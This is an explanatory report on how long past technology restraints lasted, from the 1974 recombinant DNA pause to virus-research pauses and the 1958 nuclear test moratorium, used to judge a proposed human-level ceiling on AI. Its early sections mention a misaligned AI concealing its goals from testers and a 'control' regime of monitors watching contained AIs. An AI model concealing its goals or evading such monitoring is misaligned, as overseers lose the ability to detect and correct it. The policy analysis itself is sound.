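# How long technology bans and moratoria have lasted, and what that suggests for a human-level ceiling on AI

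## What a human-level ceiling on AI is, and how the length of a ban is measured

A human-level ceiling on AI is an enforced limit that would hold AI systems at roughly the general ability of human experts. Companies could keep building and selling systems up to that level, but nobody would be allowed to train one well past it. Supporters want the limit to last some years while researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. No government enforces such a ceiling today.

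The effect of a ceiling would depend heavily on how long it held. Nobody has tried one, so there is no direct evidence, but people have held back other technologies. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974. The nuclear powers have stopped testing more than once, and treaties or laws have restricted biological weapons, human cloning, the editing of heritable genes, and the size of navies and missile defences. Some of these restraints lasted months, and some are still in force after half a century.

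### What the ceiling would limit

The most detailed plan to include a ceiling came out in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives the clearest account of the order of events. The two countries first agree on a moving ceiling, which they raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, with AI at about the level of the top human geniuses. Alexander says the stop lasts about ten years, but the scenario's own dates put it closer to five.

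*Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a limit of this kind that would still permit narrow systems, general question-answering systems that take no action of their own, and general systems at human but not superhuman level.

"Human level" is a loose term. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, a blog post, counts an AI as human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans, but says there is no agreed definition. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, sets a much higher bar, placing the stop at the point where AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks. Inspectors could not check either standard by examining a machine, so several proposals limit something they can count, usually the computing power used for training. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement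 that caps training compute, with the signatories raising the cap in steps once they meet agreed conditions.

The number of operations used to train an AI is only a proxy for its ability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years an unchanged limit would allow systems that would have needed 243 times as much computation when the limit was set. To keep ability from rising, enforcers would have to keep lowering the limit or also restrict research into better algorithms. The MIRI proposal does restrict this research, with some reluctance. It also warns that the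 field has no reliable way to predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so whoever sets the limit would need to leave a safety margin.

### Why supporters want time at that level

Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing what broke. The worry behind a ceiling is that this method stops working once AI systems are more capable than the people checking them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, argued in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a capable system with the wrong goals might recognise this and conceal it for as long as concealment was useful. Tests would not reveal the fault, and by the time it became visible nobody could correct it. Kokotajlo also expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps redoing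 whole training runs with a different design, and those delays add up.

The ceiling is set at human level partly because systems at that level could do much of the alignment research themselves, in huge numbers and at high speed, and partly because they may still be weak enough to contain. Alexander says that the plan's safety case rests mainly on "control", meaning secured data centres where other AIs and human monitors watch what each system does. This arrangement would not contain a superintelligence. Without a ceiling, the period in which AI can both help with alignment research and be contained might be very short. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's estimate that, on its default path, only two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence. Alignment methods that work below the ceiling may also fail above it. Reed (2026), introducing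 an interview with the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving, reports Irving's view that the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they would survive the transition beyond human level.

Some people who favour restraint dislike the idea of a single stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, because nobody should assume one pause will solve the problem for good. In practice, this looks rather like Plan A's moving ceiling, with the long stop as one stage among several.

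### Two years and twenty years

Each year under a ceiling, people die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and the world stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people alive now, and assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen their expected lives as long as the risk *x* of it killing everyone satisfied (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means any risk below about 97%. If waiting is also an option, safety work can lower *x* in the meantime, and the best delay usually comes out at a single-digit number of years. The best delay is shorter if safety work goes very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

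Carlsmith gives weight to future generations and is willing to wait longer. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith counts the harm from each year of delay as the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive, plus a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe that ruins humanity's future. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for years, though maybe not for decades.

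Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk starts at 20% and each year of research removes a fifth of what remains. The risk falls to 12.8% after two years, about 2.1% after ten and about 0.2% after twenty. The first two years remove 7.2 percentage points, while the last ten remove fewer than two. From the eighteenth year on, the yearly reduction is below the lower of Carlsmith's thresholds. A twenty-year ceiling therefore removes less than three times as much risk as a two-year one, before counting the harms of waiting.

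Research may not progress so smoothly. If a usable method takes eight years to find, a two-year ceiling yields almost nothing, while one of ten years yields nearly everything. Kokotajlo, whose view is closer to this, thinks three months would be hopeless and a decade would probably be too short if humans did the research alone, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy human-level AIs helping. Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt on frontier AI, say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the necessary understanding could take decades of research. If they are right, even a ten-year ceiling could end before the problem is solved.

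How the ceiling ended would also matter. Unless the agreement limited chips too, computing power would accumulate while it was in force. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal failed and the race restarted, the race might have ten or even a hundred times the computing power it would have had otherwise, and would go faster as a result. A ceiling that collapsed before the research had produced useful results could leave the world worse off than no ceiling at all.

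### Reference classes and base rates

A restaurant example illustrates one way to estimate how long a ban will last. A friend is about to open a restaurant and wonders whether it will still be open in three years. One way to answer is to study the menu, the rent and the friend's savings. Another is to look at the 40 restaurants that opened in the same district over the past decade, 22 of which closed within three years. Those 40 restaurants are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. The share that closed, 55%, is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class or, in other problems, how soon it occurred.

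Forecasters start from the base rate and then adjust it for whatever is special about the case. They start there because a plan covers only the problems its author has thought of, while the record of past cases also includes burst pipes, divorces and a year of roadworks outside the front door. Choosing the class of past cases is hard. If only three of the 40 restaurants served the food the friend plans to serve, those three are too few to learn much from, but a class of every small business in the country would consist mostly of businesses unlike a restaurant.

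Writers on AI agreements already reason this way, but from very few cases. AI 2040 says that treaties can't last forever and cites only the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, which fell apart after thirty years. Alexander adds the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years. A range of two to thirty years is too wide to be much of a forecast, since it includes both a ceiling that achieves almost nothing and one that outlasts its usefulness.

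### How to time a restraint

A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary, whether voluntary or legally binding. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, although people also use the word loosely for any restraint. A numerical limit allows a technology up to a stated size, number or power, as when a treaty lets each navy keep a set tonnage of battleships. A human-level ceiling is a numerical limit in form, even if its supporters call it a pause. Under a ban on a weapon, having even one is a violation, and a country that complies will gradually lose the skill to make it. Under a numerical limit, everyone can go right up to the limit and have the staff and equipment ready to go further, and disputes are about how to count.

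The legal life of a restraint runs from the day it takes effect until its members lift it, let it expire or renounce it. The time to first breach runs from the same day until someone who is bound by the restraint, or whom others expect to observe it, first does what it forbids. The two can differ greatly. Suppose eight countries ban a type of fishing sonar under a treaty that takes effect on 1 January 1970. One of them has two trawlers using the sonar that night and never stops them. The other seven find out in 1994 and protest, but they keep the treaty until all eight agree to end it on 1 January 2020. Its legal life is fifty years, and its time to first breach is zero.

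The treaty was probably a success for the fish, since seven fleets did without the sonar for half a century. The same record would be less reassuring for a technology where one violation is enough to do the damage, and supporters of a ceiling fear that training a single system far beyond human level would be such a violation. The time to first breach therefore matters more for AI than for fishing. It is also the harder of the two measures to establish, because cheats hide what they do. The earliest known breach shows only that the first one happened no later than that.

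A restraint ended by design if its makers lifted it because it had served its purpose or because replacement rules were ready. It ended by collapse if a participant abandoned it before it had served its purpose. Finke makes much the same distinction for AI agreements, and reports that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties in a survey of precedents sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave early. Treaties that expire on a set date with no successor are hard to classify, because that requires judging whether the original purpose still mattered to the members at that point.

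Many restraints have not ended. A ban still in force gives only a minimum duration, so it is easy to miscalculate the average. Suppose one ban lasted 4 years, another lasted 10, and a third began 40 years ago and is still in force. Averaging the two finished bans gives 7 years but leaves out the longest ban. Treating the third as if it ended today gives an average of 18 years, which will be too low if that ban continues. Statisticians have standard methods for handling such incomplete records.

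### Which restraints belong in the comparison

A case belongs in the reference class for a ceiling if people deliberately restrained a technology that someone was both able and tempted to pursue. A law against time machines would not qualify, because nobody can build one. Technologies abandoned for lack of customers don't qualify either, however long they have gone unused.

The research group AI Impacts has gathered cases on a similar principle. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for situations in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held off because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The case studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa (2023) draws together their lessons in *What we've learned so far from our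 technological temptations project*.

That test is too strict about motives for judging duration. Governments that gave up nuclear tests feared for themselves as well as for others, and so would governments that agreed to an AI ceiling. The test is also too lax, because it doesn't require an explicit rule. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a catalogue of such cases, dates the resistance to geoengineering from either 1974 or 2006, 32 years apart, because no single announcement marked its start. A law, a treaty or a public declaration provides a starting date and makes clear what would count as a breach.

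However the cases are selected, the record is biased because it includes only restraints that took effect, not proposals that were never adopted. It can therefore help estimate how long a ceiling would last once it existed, but not whether governments would ever agree to one.

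## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and later pauses in virus research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s researchers learned to put a gene from one organism into a bacterium, which then copied the gene every time it divided. This let biologists study genes that had been out of reach, but nobody knew whether some of the altered bacteria might cause disease. In July 1974 several of the method's inventors asked colleagues around the world to stop part of the work, and they apparently did so for about seven months.

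The 1974 pause was close in length to the six-month pause proposed to AI developers in a 2023 open letter. Accounts of the 1974 episode often merge the pause with the safety rules that replaced it. The pause was over by March 1975, but the rules stayed strict until the end of 1978, and a weaker version still exists.

### From a postponed experiment to a public letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, who taught there, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), decided that autumn to postpone putting the DNA into *E. coli*. Donald Fredrickson later directed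 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, while it was writing the safety rules.

In 1971 one laboratory could decide for itself whether to go ahead, because hardly anyone else had the skill to do the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler method. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the magazine *Distillations*, reports that scientists then began calling Berg to request materials for alarming experiments, and that when Berg asked about the risks, they had not thought about them at all. In June 1973, after Boyer described the new method at a conference, the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974.

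Before the 1974 pause, researchers had copied a frog gene in bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a recent history, describes that experiment as the immediate trigger for the pause, because it suggested that bacteria could copy almost any gene, including a dangerous one.

The group announced its conclusions on 18 July, and *Science* printed them on 26 July as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The group asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or to the DNA of other viruses. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated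 the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. For a third type, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the group asked scientists only to weigh the experiments carefully. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in the following year.

The signatories had no power over other scientists, so they decided where to draw the line partly by what they thought those scientists would accept. David Baltimore, one of the eleven signatories, later explained that colleagues would agree to the first two restrictions without much thought, but that the case against the third type of experiment was vaguer and would have made it harder to win support for the whole letter. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study that MIRI published for its lessons about AI safety, quotes his explanation.

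### How the Asilomar meeting ended the pause

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast from 24 to 27 February 1975, along with sixteen journalists and a few lawyers. On the second day James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called for an end to the moratorium. He had signed the letter calling for it, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in six months.

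Knowledge of the hazards had barely changed. The meeting's summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), admits that the risks had proved extremely difficult to evaluate and gives this ignorance as the reason for caution. The participants could agree to resume because they had found a way to work without knowing how large the risks were. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, urged them to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. That night, a group of specialists designed, on paper, a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria. The participants also graded experiments by estimated risk and matched each grade to a level of protection. Berg later said that this grading turned the debate around, according to the teaching case *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant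 DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

Fear of legal consequences also helped push the scientists toward agreement. On the last evening, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that they could be liable for any harm their experiments did, and that the Department of Labor might have authority over their laboratories. Several participants remembered this session as the point when they could no longer leave without a set of recommendations.

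The organisers spent the night writing a statement and hoped to avoid a vote on it, because they expected to lose. The next morning Brenner forced a vote on a sentence that ended "the pause is over", and nearly everyone agreed. Only four or five people opposed the full statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the letter seven months earlier. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

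The moratorium formally lasted 216 days, from the letter's publication to that vote. It ended by design, since replacement rules were ready. It is less clear whether it had served its purpose, because the letter had called for a better evaluation of the hazards or adequate means of containing them, and in February 1975 the weakened bacteria were still mainly a proposal.

For some laboratories the delay was much longer than 216 days. The Asilomar statement divided experiments into four grades, from minimal to high risk. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while high-risk ones needed airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Under the letter, scientists could copy mammalian genes in bacteria after careful thought, but the statement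 required a more secure laboratory and weakened bacteria that nobody could yet supply.

This probably explains why accounts disagree about when work restarted. Peterson says the experiments resumed after the NIH published full guidelines in mid-1976, and Watson remembered a delay of a couple of years. Fredrickson treats the vote at Asilomar as the end of the pause. The voluntary halt did end there, but scientists who lacked a suitable laboratory still had to wait for one.

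### Did everyone observe it?

The usual account is that nobody broke the moratorium. Grace writes that scientists universally adhered to it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. The notes in Grace's study trace the claim to two retrospective articles, one by Berg and one by Berg and Singer. As organisers of Asilomar, Berg and Singer were well placed to hear of a breach, but they also had an interest in protecting the pause's reputation. Nobody inspected laboratories during those seven months, so the organisers could know only of breaches that somebody admitted or published.

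Johnson, who was not one of the organisers, recalled in a later article on genetic engineering that work, including in Johnson's own organisation, had halted until after Asilomar. Within a month of the letter, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments of the first type that were already under way. In Britain the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's work in the field, in effect banned the experiments. Peterson adds that one commercial supplier stated in a printed notice enclosed with its enzymes that it had supplied them on the understanding that nobody would use them for the deferred work.

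Other evidence suggests some caution. In 1972 the NIH began asking outside researchers to sign a memorandum of understanding before it sent them samples of potentially hazardous hybrid viruses. Fredrickson notes that a number of them did not honor it. These scientists worked in much the same field a year or two before the pause, and each had personally signed the agreement. The letter also had no power over secret military work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA methods, although no evidence places that work in the months of the pause.

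The pause therefore has no known breach, which is weaker than universal observance. In openly published research it seems to have held very well.

### Why scientists complied

The field was small, and the people best able to break the moratorium had called for it. Berg, Cohen and Boyer had developed the methods, and all three signed the letter. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the results to get credit for them, which would have revealed the violation to the scientists who reviewed papers and grant applications. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, doubted in 2003 that such a voluntary agreement could work again, because the field had grown so much and commercial competition was more intense.

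Public money probably mattered too, although nobody made the 1974 moratorium a condition of American grants. The NIH paid for most of the research, over 90% of it by Baltimore's estimate, and it promised prompt action on the letter's recommendations the day Berg's group announced them. Scientists who depended on NIH grants had good reason to avoid antagonizing the agency.

The pause was also easy to comply with, because it covered only two types of experiment and the letter named a meeting that would take place within months. A laboratory that complied lost little ground to its rivals as long as they complied too. Even so, scientists were growing impatient. Watson recalled being depressed at not knowing whether the delay would last six months or several years, and called himself a "jackass" for having signed. While the NIH was still drafting its guidelines, Fredrickson was warned that the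 scientists were close to mutiny, even though the interim rules already allowed much of the work. A total halt of two or three years would have been much harder for the same people to accept, and we can't tell from the record whether they would have complied.

### The rules after the pause

Turning the Asilomar statement into working rules took another sixteen months. In the summer of 1975 the NIH committee produced a draft that many biologists thought too lax, and 48 of them signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December, and the NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

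The NIH guidelines set two requirements for each kind of experiment. The National Library of Medicine describes four physical levels, P1 to P4, ranging from ordinary good practice to the precautions used for the deadliest known germs. Three biological levels, EK1 to EK3, set how much scientists had to weaken the bacteria. At EK2, for example, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. Grace reports that Church and other researchers tested some of the weakened strains decades later and found them hardier than their makers had believed.

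The NIH had no regulatory power to enforce its guidelines and too few staff to check on laboratories, so it relied on committees at each university and on the threat of withdrawing grants. Companies that took no NIH money could legally have ignored the guidelines. Berg thought they complied more carefully than most universities, because they could afford secure buildings and feared that angry neighbours would picket them.

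On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, had asked in the press whether scientists might create a monster. Two weeks later the council imposed a three-month moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in the city, which it later extended to six months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who visited laboratories and listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. In 1977 the city adopted the NIH rules as local law with some additions, including health monitoring. This moratorium also ended by design, although it lasted twice as long as planned. The people who imposed it did not do the research themselves, and most had little to lose from a longer delay, but they let the work resume once they had rules they trusted.

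The first known breach of the NIH guidelines came within nine months. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, was trying to copy the rat insulin gene, which several laboratories were competing to copy, and used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The researcher destroyed the bacteria on 19 March 1977 and later repeated the work with a carrier that the NIH certified in April. The laboratory announced its success in May. The public learned of the earlier attempt only in the autumn, through reports including Science News' *Insulin Gene Researchers Admit Breach of Rules* (1977). The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field questioned how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group doing similar experiments was taking considerably longer.

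The breach did no harm, and the laboratory might have succeeded first without it. But the rules were less than a year old when a team racing its competitors committed the first known breach, and about six months passed between the destruction of the bacteria and the public admission. The whole moratorium of 1974 lasted only slightly longer than that delay, which is a reason not to read too much into the lack of known breaches during it.

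Congress considered tougher restrictions. By 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, one of which would have punished violations with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. None passed. Berg attributed their failure to money, particularly the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares. But the share sale came in October 1980, about two years after the bills had lost momentum. Lobbying by scientists and the continued absence of accidents better explain the timing.

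The case for strict rules had been weakening. In 1977 specialists at a meeting concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, never published, in which he counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of that year, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and loosened the guidelines again in 1981.

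Most of this reassurance depended on experiments that a longer moratorium would have delayed. Fredrickson points out that the answers the Asilomar participants needed would have to come from the very experiments they were thinking of forbidding. The graded rules let researchers gather that evidence by starting with safer experiments and moving on to riskier ones, which a complete halt would have prevented.

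### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of the new methods in weapons. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticism Grace reports, thought the meeting could therefore supply only part of what a public policy needed. Participants considered whether scientists could do their experiments safely, but not what companies, armies or doctors might do with the results. Krimsky also objected to the choice of participants, most of whom came from fields that would benefit from the research. The activist group Science for the People had sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but participants never formally discussed the letter.

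Berg and Singer replied years later that the omissions were deliberate. They argued that the meeting had only a few days, and that it was too early to debate speculative uses when laboratories were waiting to know whether planned experiments were safe. Berg told Grace that the scientists felt they had no control over weapons and little useful to say about them. Berg and Baltimore thought the meeting reached agreement because its agenda was narrow. They contrasted it with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people who disagreed about when life begins did not address each other's arguments.

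The reply is fairly convincing on human genetic engineering, which was decades away and returned as a separate dispute over germline editing. It is weaker on weapons. One of Asilomar's working groups wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest potential hazard of all and called for a treaty to prohibit them. Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency about the danger soon after the meeting.

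The narrow agenda also helps explain why the pause was so short. Its organisers had set themselves a technical problem, and they found a technical answer. If they had also tried to agree on eugenics and biological warfare before ending the pause, it would probably have lasted much longer or ended without any agreement.

### The influenza pause of 2012

Virus research has gone through three pauses since 2012. All concerned what officials call gain-of-function research, work that might make a germ more dangerous or help it spread more easily.

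Influenza researchers called the first of the later pauses themselves. Late in 2011, a dispute broke out over whether journals should publish two studies of how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Advisers to the US government wanted the journals to leave out some details. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including the leaders of both studies, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days so that governments and others could discuss it.

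The 60 days ended in March with the discussion unfinished, and the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date. The advisers changed their minds about publication that spring, and both papers had appeared by the end of June, but the pause continued. The researchers ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, about six times as long as they had announced. They lifted it only for countries whose governments had settled the conditions for the work. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, had to wait for the US government to finish its rules, which it published the following month.

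Like the signatories of 1974, the influenza researchers were few, knew one another well and depended on public funders, but they had less control over when their pause ended. Berg's group organised the meeting that would decide the matter, and the NIH adopted its conclusions within a day. The influenza researchers had tied their pause to decisions by several governments, none of which had promised to decide within 60 days. Their pause overran, as did the Cambridge moratorium, so an announced length is poor evidence of how long a pause will last.

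### The US funding pauses of 2014 and 2025

The US government began the second virus pause on 17 October 2014, after a summer of safety lapses at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. It set no end date, but said the pause would last while the government assessed the risks and benefits and wrote a new policy.

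That took three years and two months. The government's biosecurity advisers delivered their recommendations in May 2016, and the NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when its parent department published a procedure for reviewing such proposals before funding them. This pause also ended as planned, but it lasted more than five times as long as the 1974 moratorium.

The pause could last that long partly because some research could continue. The NIH counted 21 affected projects at the start and later allowed ten of them to resume, which removed some of the pressure to end the pause entirely. The pause also covered only US federal funding. Laboratories abroad with other funding could carry on, and private funders had no legal duty to join.

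Whether anyone breached the pause depends on what it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover a coronavirus project run by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance with a laboratory in Wuhan, China. Critics have argued ever since that it did. If they are right, the project breached the pause with official permission. The dispute is over the phrase "reasonably anticipated", because the pause applied to experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous, and scientists often disagree beforehand about what an experiment will do.

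The third pause began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, a day before a stricter review policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. The order required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight, and set no date for resuming that funding. It also placed a moratorium on federally funded work of this kind within the United States until the White House had a replacement policy.

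The order allowed 120 days to write a replacement, but the White House missed the deadline in early September 2025. At the end of 2025 there was still no replacement, and the suspension remained in force. By then it had lasted about three weeks longer than the 1974 moratorium.

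## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the partial test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. This first halt lasted about 34 months and ended because one of them resumed testing, whereas the pauses of 1974, 2012 and 2014 ended once there were rules to replace them. In 1963 the same three governments signed a narrower ban, which is still in force 63 years later. The weapons and the rivalry had hardly changed in between, so the difference in how long the two lasted probably has a lot to do with what each one covered.

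### What a test explosion provides

In the 1950s designers could calculate part of what happens inside a nuclear bomb, but they did not trust a new design until they had exploded one. A test showed whether the device worked and measured its yield, the energy it released. Other tests helped designers make warheads that were lighter, were more powerful for their weight or needed less plutonium and uranium. Some tests measured what an explosion did to ships and missiles. Under Soviet doctrine, every device had to be tested before it entered service. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought this dogmatic. He urged the government to rely more on computers and on experiments that stopped short of a full explosion (proposals reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023).

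A test halt slows the development of new weapon designs but leaves existing arsenals in place. This makes it a fairly close parallel to a limit on training new AI systems, which would leave existing systems in use.

Most early tests took place in the open air, where an explosion can lift radioactive material high enough to drift round the world before it comes down as fallout. In 1954 an American test released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill, according to Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005), in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*. Sakharov calculated that the radioactive carbon from a single one-megaton bomb, even a "clean" one, would cause 6,600 deaths over the next 8,000 years. Such estimates depend on the assumption that even a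 tiny dose does some harm. The American designer Edward Teller and most of Sakharov's Soviet colleagues argued that tests were practically safe, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

Fallout gave people in countries without nuclear weapons a personal reason to care who was testing. But a government could avoid most of the fallout by testing underground. By 1958, American officials had written in a draft statement that if the United States resumed testing after a halt, it could do much of it underground. The draft appears in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*.

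### A halt without an agreement

The Soviet Union acted first, announcing at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing unilaterally. This put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Americans and British kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about six months.

Meanwhile, Western and Soviet experts had met in Geneva and agreed that a system for detecting tests was technically feasible. On 22 August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested during that year. Under a treaty, the halt could continue a year at a time, as long as an inspection system was working and other arms-control talks were making progress.

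Both superpowers tested intensively until the negotiations opened on 31 October. The United States and Britain stopped that day, but the Soviet Union continued into early November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too. The moratorium therefore began without a common text or starting date.

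Negotiators in Geneva tried to turn the halt into a treaty but could not agree on underground tests. Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the air or under water, but an underground explosion mainly produces a tremor, and seismologists at the time often could not tell a small one from an earthquake. American scientists also worried that a country could cheat by muffling an explosion in a large cavity. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had once worked as a miner, told the American disarmament adviser John McCloy that this was practically impossible. When McCloy mentioned salt mines, Khrushchev replied that even those were small excavations, according to the Soviet minutes, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

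Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would accept only a few visits, and in 1961 it demanded that a three-member "troika" run the inspectorate instead of a single neutral official. The troika would have one member from each bloc and one from a neutral country, and any of them could block a decision. Khrushchev told McCloy that travelling inspectors would be spies, and compared them to the U-2, the American spy plane Soviet forces had shot down in 1960.

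In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt in testing to the end of the year. The next day, Time magazine reported, the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would lapse in two days, and he blamed Soviet experts for refusing to discuss underground detection seriously (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). From then on the United States considered itself free to test, and promised only to announce any resumption beforehand.

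Measured by the American pledge, the moratorium formally lasted 14 months. For the next 20 months the three countries did not test, although only the Soviet Union had promised not to, and its promise was conditional. On 13 February 1960, six weeks after the American pledge lapsed, France exploded its first bomb. France had never joined the halt, and it tested twice more that year. Taken literally, the Soviet condition no longer held, yet the Soviet Union waited another 18 months to test because neither superpower wanted to be blamed for resuming first. American intelligence analysts later thought that in the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders had been expecting the United States to resume testing, which would have freed the Soviet Union to do the same.

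### Preparing to resume

Both sides planned for the end of the moratorium while it was still in force. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, US defence secretary McElroy reported that he had ordered preparations for a small series of tests from February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. The United States never held either series, and it let some of its testing capacity run down. On 16 August 1961, its air force disbanded the unit that had supported atmospheric tests.

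Khalturin and colleagues found that the Soviet Union used the moratorium to create a test area on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya for atmospheric explosions of around 100 megatons, more than six times the size of the largest American test. It also founded a settlement for underground testing in 1959, began digging five tunnels in May 1960 and had two of them ready a year later. These preparations did not break the moratorium, because no country had agreed to refrain from them.

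It is hard to say when these preparations stopped being a precaution. Time's *The Atom* reported in September 1961 that most of the magazine's experts believed the Russians must have been preparing for at least a year. The *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) put the decision to resume testing in late July, and judged that work at the test sites had been under way for many months in case it was needed. On 26 July Khrushchev told McCloy that designers had many inventions and were pressing to test them, but that he had so far managed to resist. The same month, he told Soviet weapons scientists at a Kremlin meeting that testing would resume, and only Sakharov openly objected. Khrushchev had either already decided when he spoke to McCloy or decided within days.

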